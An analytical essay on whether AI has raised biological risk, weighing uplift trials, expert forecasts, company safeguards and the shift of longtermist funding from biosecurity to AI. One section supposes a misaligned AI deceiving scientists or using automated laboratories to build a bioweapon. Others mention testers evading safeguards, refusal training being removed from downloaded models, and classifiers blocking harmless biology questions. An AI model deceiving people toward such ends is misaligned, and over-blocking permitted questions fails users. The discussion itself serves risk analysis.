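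Biosecurity experts had also long been reassured by the need for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and can't easily look up. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measured part of this knowledge. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and test-takers have to work out what happened. Richard Moulange, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Wiblin (2026) that a question usually has several correct answers and that anyone who misses one gets no marks. Virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, teams of virologists scored about 40%, and the best AI model scored about 45%.

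Scores like these don't show whether a person can use the advice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

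*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which had a very different result. The trial randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus.

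| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a doubling. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

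Sceptics can fairly cite this trial as evidence that laboratory skill is still the main barrier. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that many had used plans that could not have worked. In one task, 60 people with AI got as far as asking for materials, and 12 succeeded. Only 29 of the 60 had used a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded. Before the review, nearly all the failures had looked like sound plans carried out badly at the bench. Bad advice from the AI explained some of the failures, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

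The 41% figure may overstate the novices' ability, because people who recognised a good plan were probably also more capable in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case that only a lack of hands-on skill held people back.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that sceptics fail to distinguish between skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hand techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial doesn't contradict their estimates, since its 39 four-hour sessions add up to only about four weeks of full-time work.

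An attacker could take longer than that, but would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied. Both SecureBio, where Jia and her colleagues work, and the sceptics are extrapolating from harmless exercises. The sceptics have the stronger case about complete beginners using the AI of mid-2025, but the trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Trained scientists and design tools

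Moulange thinks researchers have focused too much on beginners, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. Someone with no skill may fail however good the advice is, and a large state programme may not need any advice. He expects AI to be most useful to people between these extremes, who have real training but can't do everything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that organised groups can use AI's advice better than individuals, because they can pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement there could matter more.

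The evidence on trained people comes largely from Anthropic's tests of its own models. According to Moulange, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave biologists with doctorates little help on weapons-relevant tasks, Claude Opus 4 gave them meaningful help, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought them close to a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. These tests used written tasks. Nobody has published a comparable trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work, which would test Moulange's claim more directly.

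By September 2026, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) that its 5.1 models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the models could not yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's next trial measured how far AI could speed up difficult biological research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were.

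Specialised tools might increase the maximum possible harm more directly. In September 2025, scientists used Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences much as a chatbot works with text, to design complete bacteriophage genomes after training it further on about 15,000 natural ones. When they built the designs in a laboratory, many worked, and some outperformed natural phages. The most unusual differed from any known phage by about 7%.

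Moulange takes this as evidence that people can design viruses that go beyond what evolution has produced. Phages have small genomes and don't infect people, so designing a virus that spreads between humans would be much harder. Still, the phage work weakens the reassuring idea that a designer could do no better than copy nature.

He also worries about mirror bacteria, which he thinks could cause extinction. Most estimates put them more than ten years away, but some leading biologists fear that AI could shorten that time. The risk of AI helping experts matters a lot to longtermists because a skilled team that designs a new pathogen would probably cause a much larger disaster than a beginner who recreates a known one. Trials of undergraduates provide the least evidence about this risk.

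### AI systems acting on their own

Moulange argues that even a superintelligent AI would need a laboratory, equipment and people to operate it before it could make a biological weapon that kills everyone. Some stories about AI takeover barely mention the biology. The AI might get help by deceiving scientists; many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were working on vaccines.

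Automated laboratories could let an AI system work without human accomplices, so Moulange would restrict AI systems' unsupervised access to these laboratories. He would also have companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences, because an AI without its own laboratory would have to get DNA from somewhere, much as a terrorist group would.

The strongest case for counting AI safety work as biosecurity work is that it could prevent biological attacks by AI systems themselves. Researchers could do this by making sure that powerful systems don't pursue harmful goals, or by keeping them under control. This route to a biological attack also has the least direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it based the change on how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not in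 biology.

### What forecasters think AI adds

The most direct support for the claim that most biological risk depends on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey, in which 77 people, some of them superforecasters, answered questions about nearly the same event before and after they learned the results of the laboratory trial.

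| Median estimate for 2028 | Chance |
|---|---|
| **Expert study** | |
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA order screening | 0.4% |
| **Survey about the laboratory trial** | |
| Before the results | 0.3% |
| After the results | 0.2% |
| A repeat finds 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
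| A repeat finds 50% succeed with AI | 1.3% |

In the expert study, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies that four-fifths of the risk would depend on AI once it could match the best virologists on the test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, soon after they answered.

If we take their answers literally, the experts should then have raised their estimate to 1.5%. But the median in the second survey, which began after the o3 result, was still 0.3%, even though its definition of the event was slightly broader and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The surveys drew on different groups, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, people seem to find a capability more frightening when it is hypothetical than after it arrives, perhaps because by then they know that nothing terrible has followed.

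Forecasters had also expected far too much of the AI in the trial. Their median guess was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the furthest off of the three groups, with a guess of 40%. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

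Moulange gives a higher figure. The summary of his interview gives a 1–2% yearly chance of "an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026" and describes this as consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The two estimates match less closely than that suggests, because the study's 1.5% is for 2028 and covers every human-caused epidemic, with or without AI, including outbreaks too small to call a pandemic. Only 1.2 percentage points of it depend on AI.

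None of these figures measures existential risk. A toll of 100,000 deaths is about one-seventieth of COVID-19's recorded deaths. Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics works out at about 0.03% a year, roughly one-fiftieth of the 1.5%. AI could account for four-fifths of ordinary human-caused epidemics but a much larger or smaller share of those that might end civilisation.

Some biological risk clearly has nothing to do with AI. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave a 1% chance of catastrophe from natural pathogens, and biological risk experts gave 0.85%. Laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes would also continue without AI. The US government believes that Russia, Iran and North Korea have such programmes. It is fair to think that AI accounts for a large and growing share of biological risk, but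 the claim that it accounts for most of that risk depends on estimates that changed by a factor of five with the wording of a question.

### What AI companies did

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter safeguards against the theft of its models and their use for catastrophic harm. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but could no longer rule this out. According to *Bioweapons*, OpenAI likewise concluded from internal tests that its 2025 models were approaching the point where they would need stronger safeguards.

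A year later Anthropic began to sell one model in two forms, which it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was for everyone, and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved users. When small AI systems called classifiers detected that someone was asking Fable about certain subjects, a less capable model answered instead.

At first, these classifiers blocked nearly all questions about biology, including harmless ones about symptoms and test results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported a joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Biology is hard to filter because the same work can help or harm people. Developing some vaccines, for example, requires growing the pathogen. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules, which reduced these switches by about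 85% in its own tests, but it kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology.

Anthropic released its November 2026 models in the same way. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while biomedical researchers who want Mythos 5.2 have to apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Safeguards on the companies' own models have improved a good deal. Moulange said that the British government's best testers now need hours to get past them, where they once needed minutes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted from 2025 models.

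When anyone can download a model, a user can remove its training to refuse with a little further training. A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the model's training data. Undoing that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but Moulange expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years. Most specialised biology tools are already free to download, together with their data and code, so a filter on Claude doesn't restrict their use.

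### Whether AI safety is the better remedy

In the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, experts thought safeguards and screening together would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. At first, this looks like strong support for working on AI.

However, the experts judged two measures together. The first was companies keeping their most capable models closed and making their safeguards hard to evade, which people usually count as AI work. The second was governments requiring DNA companies to screen customers and orders, which people usually count as biosecurity. The result doesn't separate their effects, so a donor can't use it to decide which measure to fund.

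The case for stopping AI misuse also does not apply to AI safety work in general. Much of that work concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Alignment could prevent an AI from planning an attack on its own, but it does much less to stop a person who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, or a biologist who misuses a free design tool. Policy work that restricts the release of dangerous models would help more, but it is only part of the field.

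Physical defences work however the pathogen came about. To see what follows, take the experts' estimate that the risk would be 1.5%, with 0.3 points independent of AI and 1.2 points due to it:

| Measure | Risk avoided without AI | Risk avoided with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical defences that halve all the risk | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |
| Model safeguards that halve the part due to AI | 0 | 0.6 points |

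AI has made the physical defences five times as valuable. To match them, the safeguards would have to remove more than three-fifths of the risk due to AI. Someone who believes AI has greatly increased biological risk therefore has more reason to fund biosecurity than before.

Safeguards could still be the better investment if they cost much less. They may, because a few companies control the most capable models, while masks have to reach tens of millions of people. But those companies already pay for their own safeguards and have commercial and legal reasons to do so, so a longtermist donor probably adds more by funding work that nobody else pays for. Moulange also prefers technologies that help defenders, and says work on them is barely starting.

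The inference holds only if AI progress makes defence hopeless or AI safety work is unusually cheap and effective. Moulange thinks someone should ignore biology only if they believe nothing can keep powerful AI systems under control. Someone that pessimistic would also struggle to defend most AI safety work.

### How labels change the totals

Work that combines AI and biology can be classified as either AI or biosecurity work. Hong and colleagues list the laboratory trial's funders as including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on AI, paid for a report on AI and biology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026). Governments also combine the two. The American rule that federally funded researchers must buy DNA from companies that screen orders grew out of the 2023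 executive order on AI.

Biosecurity's budget is so much smaller that moving a little money between the headings changes the ratio a lot. This table starts from Coefficient Giving's reported totals and moves invented shares of them:

| How the money is counted | AI to biosecurity, 2024 | AI to biosecurity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 5% of AI money counts as biosecurity | 4.2 | 4.0 |
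| 10% of AI money counts as biosecurity | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% of biosecurity money counts as AI | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Counting a tenth of AI funding as biosecurity funding instead would lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding by about two-fifths. Staff counts have the same problem. If 50 of the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety work on biological risks, counting them in biosecurity instead would reduce the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity staff from about 7 to 5.

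But labels can't explain the whole shift. To bring the 2024 ratio down to 1.5, the highest estimate for around 2019 and 2020, about $49 million of that year's AI money would have to be biosecurity spending labeled as AI. That is 29% of the AI total and more than the entire reported biosecurity budget. The known examples of this are single studies and reports, which cost far less.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that AI's effect on biology drew funders out of biosecurity. Coefficient Giving was already spending 5.6 times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2024, when the published trials had found that AI gave would-be attackers little or no help. The Virology Capabilities Test, the expert forecasts and the phage genomes came in 2025, and Coefficient Giving more than doubled its biosecurity spending that year.

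## Whether COVID-19 made pandemic preparedness less neglected

COVID-19 may have pushed longtermists towards AI. A pandemic that kills millions frightens governments and wealthy donors into spending much more on preparedness. Each extra longtermist dollar then achieves less, because somebody else has already paid for the best projects. AI had caused no comparable disaster by 2020, so a donor who cares about neglectedness could move to AI without thinking pandemics any less dangerous.

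If returns to spending are logarithmic, useful spending by other funders on the worst pandemics would have had to grow roughly four- to sixfold to explain the whole shift in funding. A donor who only wants total spending to reach a certain level would react more sharply, and might withdraw a dollar for every dollar a government adds.

### What people expected in 2020

The argument appeared on the EA Forum about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Linch (2020), in *Should recent events make us more or less concerned about biorisk?*, recalled a common argument that biology was less worrying than AI because smaller biological disasters would probably come first and serve as warnings. COVID-19 looked like one of these warnings. Linch expected governments, large donors outside EA and talented young people to become much more concerned about pandemics, and so leaned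 weakly towards being less concerned about future biological risk.

In reply, Will Bradshaw agreed that societies would probably get better at handling natural pandemics, but he saw a good chance that the new energy would fade within a few years. He also feared that people would neglect engineered pandemics in their rush to deal with natural ones. Another reader argued that young people interested in biosecurity should go into the field even if it became more crowded, because it would soon have more jobs and effective altruists would still care unusually strongly about the least likely and worst events.

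SoGive, which analyses charities for donors, began with much the same expectation as Linch. It predicted that many more donors would support work on existential biological risks and that governments would invest more, though probably not enough, so it expected to become less likely to recommend the field. To check, it contacted the five organisations it knew of working on these risks. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute declined to be interviewed. Between 23 June and 4 August 2020, SoGive interviewed one senior person at each of the other four: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a biosecurity programme at Stanford, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

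The survey consisted of only four informal phone calls, and several interviewees stressed that their answers were rough. But they knew the field well, and they were pessimistic about governments. Some described a cycle "from panic to neglect", a phrase from the title of a World Bank paper, in which governments take pandemics seriously just after one and then forget about them. Catherine Rhodes, who ran the Cambridge centre, thought the opportunity for change might last three to five years. She put the chance that the world would get better at handling pandemics at about 20%.

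Megan Palmer at Stanford expected governments to prepare for a repeat of COVID-19 and to pay less attention to attacks or accidents that might look very different. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins had seen a modest rise in donors, mostly from within EA, and wasn't sure their interest would outlast the pandemic. Three of the four also said the pandemic might show would-be attackers how much damage a pathogen can do.

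SoGive concluded that COVID-19 had hardly changed donors' willingness to fund work on existential biological risk, and that the cause was, if anything, slightly more attractive than before. It was more hopeful about governments than its interviewees were. It thought governments would not soon forget a disaster of this size, and that preparedness funding might last long enough to become institutionalised and therefore harder to cut.

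One reader of the survey took that as a reason to expect biosecurity to be less neglected, since institutional budgets are much larger than charitable ones. SoGive answered that big institutions would get more money, but that the groups focused on existential risk were not getting materially more.

People certainly reasoned in 2020 that COVID-19 made pandemic preparedness less neglected, but it is much harder to find anyone who acted on that reasoning. In 2021 Simon Grimm treated the pandemic as a reason to join the biosecurity field. *Longtermists should work on AI* told even biologists to leave it, but because of the relative sizes of the risks, not because governments were already handling biosecurity.

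### What governments promised and what they paid

American relief laws of 2020 and 2021 provided about $4.6 trillion. Most of it supported households, businesses, hospitals and state governments during COVID-19, and little of it went toward preparing for a different disease.

The most ambitious proposal for future pandemics was the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), released in September. Its goals included designing, testing and reviewing a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days, and making enough for every American within 130. It put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, which averages $800 billion a year if such a pandemic comes every 20 years. The plan would cost $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing budgets, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call* (2021). The administration wanted at least $15 billion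 of this immediately, through a budget bill then before Congress, and Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, said he was "very optimistic".

His optimism was misplaced. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed instead in 2022, contained no such programme. Congress also did not provide the $88.2 billion over five years that the White House requested in its next budget. A year after the plan came out, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reported progress on only "a number of" the plan's capabilities.

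Anyone who followed funding announcements rather than appropriations could have thought biosecurity was far less neglected than it was. For example, the EA Forum post *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* at first counted the $88.2 billion request as a single year of American spending. The error, which a reader pointed out, had inflated the post's estimate of the American share of all government biosecurity spending from about 25% to 90%.

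International funding also fell short. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for developing vaccines against epidemic diseases, and the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, helps poorer countries prepare.

| Programme | Money sought or needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US plan, September 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | Congress did not fund it as a programme |
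| US budget request, 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress did not provide it |
| CEPI's five-year plan | $3.5 billion | About $1.5 billion pledged at its March 2022 summit |
| Pandemic Fund, from 2022 | Estimated international shortfall of $10.5 billion a year | About $2 billion pledged in total by 2023 |

Existing arrangements then began to weaken. Parts of the main American preparedness law lapsed in September 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. Congress had created a permanent White House pandemic office in December 2022, but the office had lost nearly all its staff by 2025. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The 2021 plan had called mRNA and similar technologies "game-changing" because they had cut the time needed to design and test a vaccine from several years to 314 days.

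WHO member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation. The remaining members deferred one of the hardest questions, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex. No country could sign the agreement until they had settled the annex.

In February 2026 an American working group asked the government to set up a White House biopreparedness office and reverse the decline in biodefence, in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2026). Budgets for that year changed little. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which runs the national medical stockpile, had $3.69 billion in its operating plan, up from $3.65 billion (ASPR 2026), an increase smaller than inflation. Total funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell by 2.7%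 to $16.3 billion, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2024, since updated).

The administration has proposed larger cuts for 2027. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut its funding by $355 million, or nearly 10%, from the year before. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows its core budget falling by about 5% and a $25 million reserve for responding rapidly to infectious diseases falling to zero. Congress may ignore these requests, as it ignored the ones for more money. But in a July 2026 report on its five-year needs, ASPR acknowledged that its stockpile budget had not kept pace with the cost of what it was supposed to store (ASPR 2026).

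The decline has not erased all of the earlier gains. 80,000 Hours reports that American biodefence spending rose from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. Prices rose by somewhat more than a quarter over those years, so spending grew by about a quarter in real terms. SoGive was therefore right that some of the money would last. Rhodes was closer on the timing, since her window of three to five years ended between 2023 and 2025, about when the preparedness law lapsed and the mRNA projects ended.

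### How much reached the worst pandemics

Longtermists mostly fear engineered pandemics, which were never the main concern of the new programmes. On the press call launching the 2021 plan, Beth Cameron, who ran biodefence at the National Security Council, said COVID-19 had exposed problems in preparedness for "a moderate pandemic". She said the plan concentrated on stopping pandemics sooner and did not cover bioterrorism or the development of biological weapons.

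DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan* (2021) gives part of the funding breakdown. The plan set aside $2.0 billion for biosafety, biosecurity and deterrence, about 3% of the total. Adding the $3.1 billion for better protective equipment, which works against any pathogen that people breathe in, brings the share to about 8%. Some of the other funding could have helped too, particularly for early-warning systems that sequence viruses in wastewater. Vaccines for every virus family would also be useful, though someone designing a pathogen could try to get around them.

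If the real growth in American biodefence spending since 2019, about $5 billion a year, followed the same proportions, between $150 million and $400 million a year of new money went to work that matters a good deal for the worst pandemics. This is a guess, because Congress never adopted the plan and agencies may have divided the increase quite differently.

The agencies' current priorities partly support the guess. About 65% of the stockpile agency's estimated five-year need is for products that work against several threats or against newly emerging diseases, and such products could be valuable against an engineered pathogen. But the largest single threat in its plans is pandemic influenza, followed by infections that resist antimicrobial drugs. Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that drug resistance could threaten civilisation at all. In 80,000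 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, he cited a worst-case model in which it killed 100 million people over 35 years, and noted that humanity had spent most of its past without antibiotics.

One exception is the 2026 federal budget, which includes money to develop a detection system called Biothreat Radar. According to 80,000 Hours, SecureBio thinks the system could give reliable early warning across the United States if the government sets it up properly.

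The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who counted 160 people working on existential biological risk attributes the wider pattern to the attitudes of public health and biodefence experts. Public health experts have warned about pandemics for decades but tend to see engineered ones as outside their job. Biodefence specialists worry about weapons, but many are reluctant to think about attacks whose effects would reach far beyond a battlefield. A government can therefore spend heavily on both fields and still do little about a pathogen that might kill most of humanity.

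Private donors did not fill the gap. 80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting outbreaks. Philanthropy provides only about $1 billion of this, according to the same estimate, and perhaps 4% of that, or about $40 million, goes to the areas most relevant to global catastrophes. EA donors alone had given biosecurity close to that amount in 2019. The figures are similar partly because those areas were identified largely by looking at what EA funders paid for. The similarity still suggests that few outside donors had moved into them.

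### Biosecurity already had more money than AI safety

Lewis's article also contains the best-known comparison of spending on the two problems. He estimated that the world spent about $1 billion a year on reducing global catastrophic biological risks, after discounting the large amounts of spending that do little against the worst events. AI safety received tens of millions. He did not explain how he calculated the discount, and he called the $1 billion figure a "guesstimate".

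The article dates from around March 2020 and describes COVID-19 as a crisis that was still likely to get much worse, so its funding figure can't include money that governments provided because of the pandemic. Biosecurity looked about 25 times as well funded as AI safety before COVID-19 had changed anybody's budget. Longtermists who cared about neglectedness had a reason to prefer AI in 2019, when their own donors were dividing their money about equally between the two fields.

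The ratio depends almost entirely on whose money counts:

| What the count includes | Biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful spending, as Lewis saw it in 2020 | $1 billion | About $40 million | 25 |
| EA donors only, 2019 | $41 million | $40 million | 1 |
| All useful spending, 2026, a rough update | $1.6 billion | Over $1 billion | At most 1.6 |
| Coefficient Giving only, 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 0.2 |

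The third row assumes that useful biosecurity spending grew in line with American biodefence spending. Its AI figure covers only what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, some of it for later years, and leaves out other donors, governments and AI companies. Even by the measure that makes biosecurity look least neglected, its funding lead over AI safety has almost disappeared since 2020 because AI safety funding grew so fast.

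The spending estimates are also uncertain. Lewis put American biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019, while 80,000 Hours now puts American biodefence spending that year at $17 billion. Lewis counted two lines worth $1.6 billion each from a health security budget of about $14 billion, and the newer figure clearly counts much more. So large a gap for one country in one year makes any global ratio doubtful. It matters less for changes over time, as long as the definition stays the same.

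Lewis's $1 billion, about $1.3 billion in 2026 prices, is the starting point for estimating what changed after 2020. Adding $150 million to $400 million a year would lower the value of the next dollar by roughly 10–25%. This effect is real but far smaller than a four- to sixfold shift in funding. The effect would have been larger if governments had paid for the whole 2021 plan.

A possible exception is a donor who gives a dollar less for every dollar a government spends, because even $150 million a year is several times what EA donors were giving. But such a donor would have had no reason to fund biosecurity in 2019 either, when perhaps a billion dollars of useful spending was already in place. Open Philanthropy was giving biosecurity tens of millions a year, so it evidently thought that most government money was a poor substitute for its own.

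Government money can also make longtermist work more valuable. Lewis thought there was a strong case for joining government agencies and other large institutions, because so much money and talent was already devoted to closely related work and a few people might redirect some of it. He thought another competent scientist could easily replace an effective altruist who developed vaccines, but not one who decided how to divide a science budget. Redirecting 1% of today's American biodefence budget would move $270 million, more than Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by early September. On this reasoning, larger budgets after COVID-19 should have attracted some longtermists to biosecurity.

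The timing is also evidence against crowding. EA members' ratings of biosecurity rose between 2020 and 2022, when governments were promising the most money, and slipped after 2022 as those promises went unfulfilled. Coefficient Giving kept its biosecurity budget about level throughout. It might have raised that budget if governments had shown less interest, in which case crowding would partly explain why biosecurity did not grow. But in its published explanations for its AI spending, it has mainly cited timelines, research opportunities and new donors.

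### When neglect became an argument for biosecurity

By the autumn of 2025 some people who worked on AI were using neglectedness to argue for biosecurity. On 2 October Ajeya Cotra posted that a number of generalists should switch to biosecurity, even though she puts the existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She especially had in mind people frustrated by how hard it is to tell whether AI work does any good, people trained in engineering or the hard sciences, and people who would rather solve technical problems than do politics but don't suit machine learning research. She stressed that biosecurity was not her field.

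Cotra's advice holds only if biosecurity is tractable enough to make up for the smaller risk. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, about six times the 160 in existential biosecurity. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, biosecurity would have to be about twice as tractable as AI safety. At the ends most favourable to biosecurity, 20% for AI and 3% for biosecurity, the two have nearly equal priority even if they are equally tractable.

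Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied the next day. He asked what the biological estimate covered and objected that comparing the chances of catastrophe leaves out much of the reason to work on AI, since people might also shape how good a future with advanced AI is or prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. He added that, as a general rule, it makes sense to work on whatever will most determine the future, particularly if it may arrive soon.

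Cotra accepted that this was a much stronger reason to choose AI, for anyone who is moved by it and suited to the work. But she said that the great majority of generalists in AI work on preventing AI takeover or more ordinary misuse, which she considered fairly comparable with preventing pandemics. Lifland's objection is a good argument against ranking the causes by risk alone, but a weaker argument for the jobs that most of those generalists have.

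David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written at length against high estimates of biological risk, said on 5 October that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology. He said he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about, and that what they did tell him was not very plausible. Snyder-Beattie replied the same day that he would consider mirror life an existential risk if the world were unprepared for it.

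Mirror life is a concrete answer, and 38 scientists had published a detailed warning about it in December 2024. However, nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, and one example can't show that the overall risk is as high as 1–3%. If Thorstad is right and the true figure is, say, a tenth of Cotra's, biosecurity would need to be about twenty times as tractable as AI safety for her advice to hold.

Others gave similar advice. In *julianhazell's quick takes*, julianhazell admitted not having thought about it a great deal but was quite confident that generalists should at least strongly consider biosecurity. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* gave its advice only to the next three to five ambitious people who could not decide between the two fields. According to the post, biosecurity already had a clear plan and available funding but lacked people who could take on a large project and run it themselves.

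80,000 Hours still disagrees with Cotra about which problem is more neglected. Its current profile of catastrophic pandemics says that interest in AI safety began to grow rapidly in 2023, but that AI remains neglected compared with biosecurity. Both can be right, because 80,000 Hours counts the whole established biosecurity field, while Cotra counts only work on the worst biological risks. Cotra's comparison is more useful for someone deciding where to work, provided that the established field does little about those risks.

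Biosecurity became relatively neglected on Cotra's measure mainly because AI safety grew fast between 2022 and 2025. Governments also let some preparedness programmes lapse in those years, but little of the programmes' money had ever been aimed at the risks she had in mind.

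## Secrecy about dangerous information and the growth of biosecurity

Thorstad had difficulty finding out what people were worried about partly because many effective altruists who work on biosecurity avoid describing the worst threats, in case the description helps someone carry one out. AI safety researchers mostly argue about their fears in public. If secrecy made biosecurity harder to understand, trust and join, it could have kept the field small while AI safety grew, even among people who thought the two problems about equally important.

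### The case for keeping quiet

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or a general idea whose details a capable person could work out. Even pointing to something already published can help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search through many methods to find one that works. The paper catalogues these dangers but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so it doesn't show that secrecy is usually right.

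In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied the concept to biology, where most knowledge can both help and harm. They argued that the danger of publishing an idea depends on who might use it. Publishing an easily discovered idea adds little risk from a sophisticated state programme, which will probably discover it anyway, but could alert less capable attackers who might never have thought of it. They advised scientists to consider the danger before starting an experiment, and to release results in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers.

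Openness and secrecy can both backfire. Lewis and colleagues note that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop, but withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

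*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), by Tessa Alexanian and Chris Bakerlee, who worked on biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known advice for newcomers. It asks people not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to focus on defences that work against many pathogens. It also asks them to consult others before publishing anything risky, because it takes only one person to release a secret. If 25 people independently discover something dangerous and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there is a 72% chance that at least one will.

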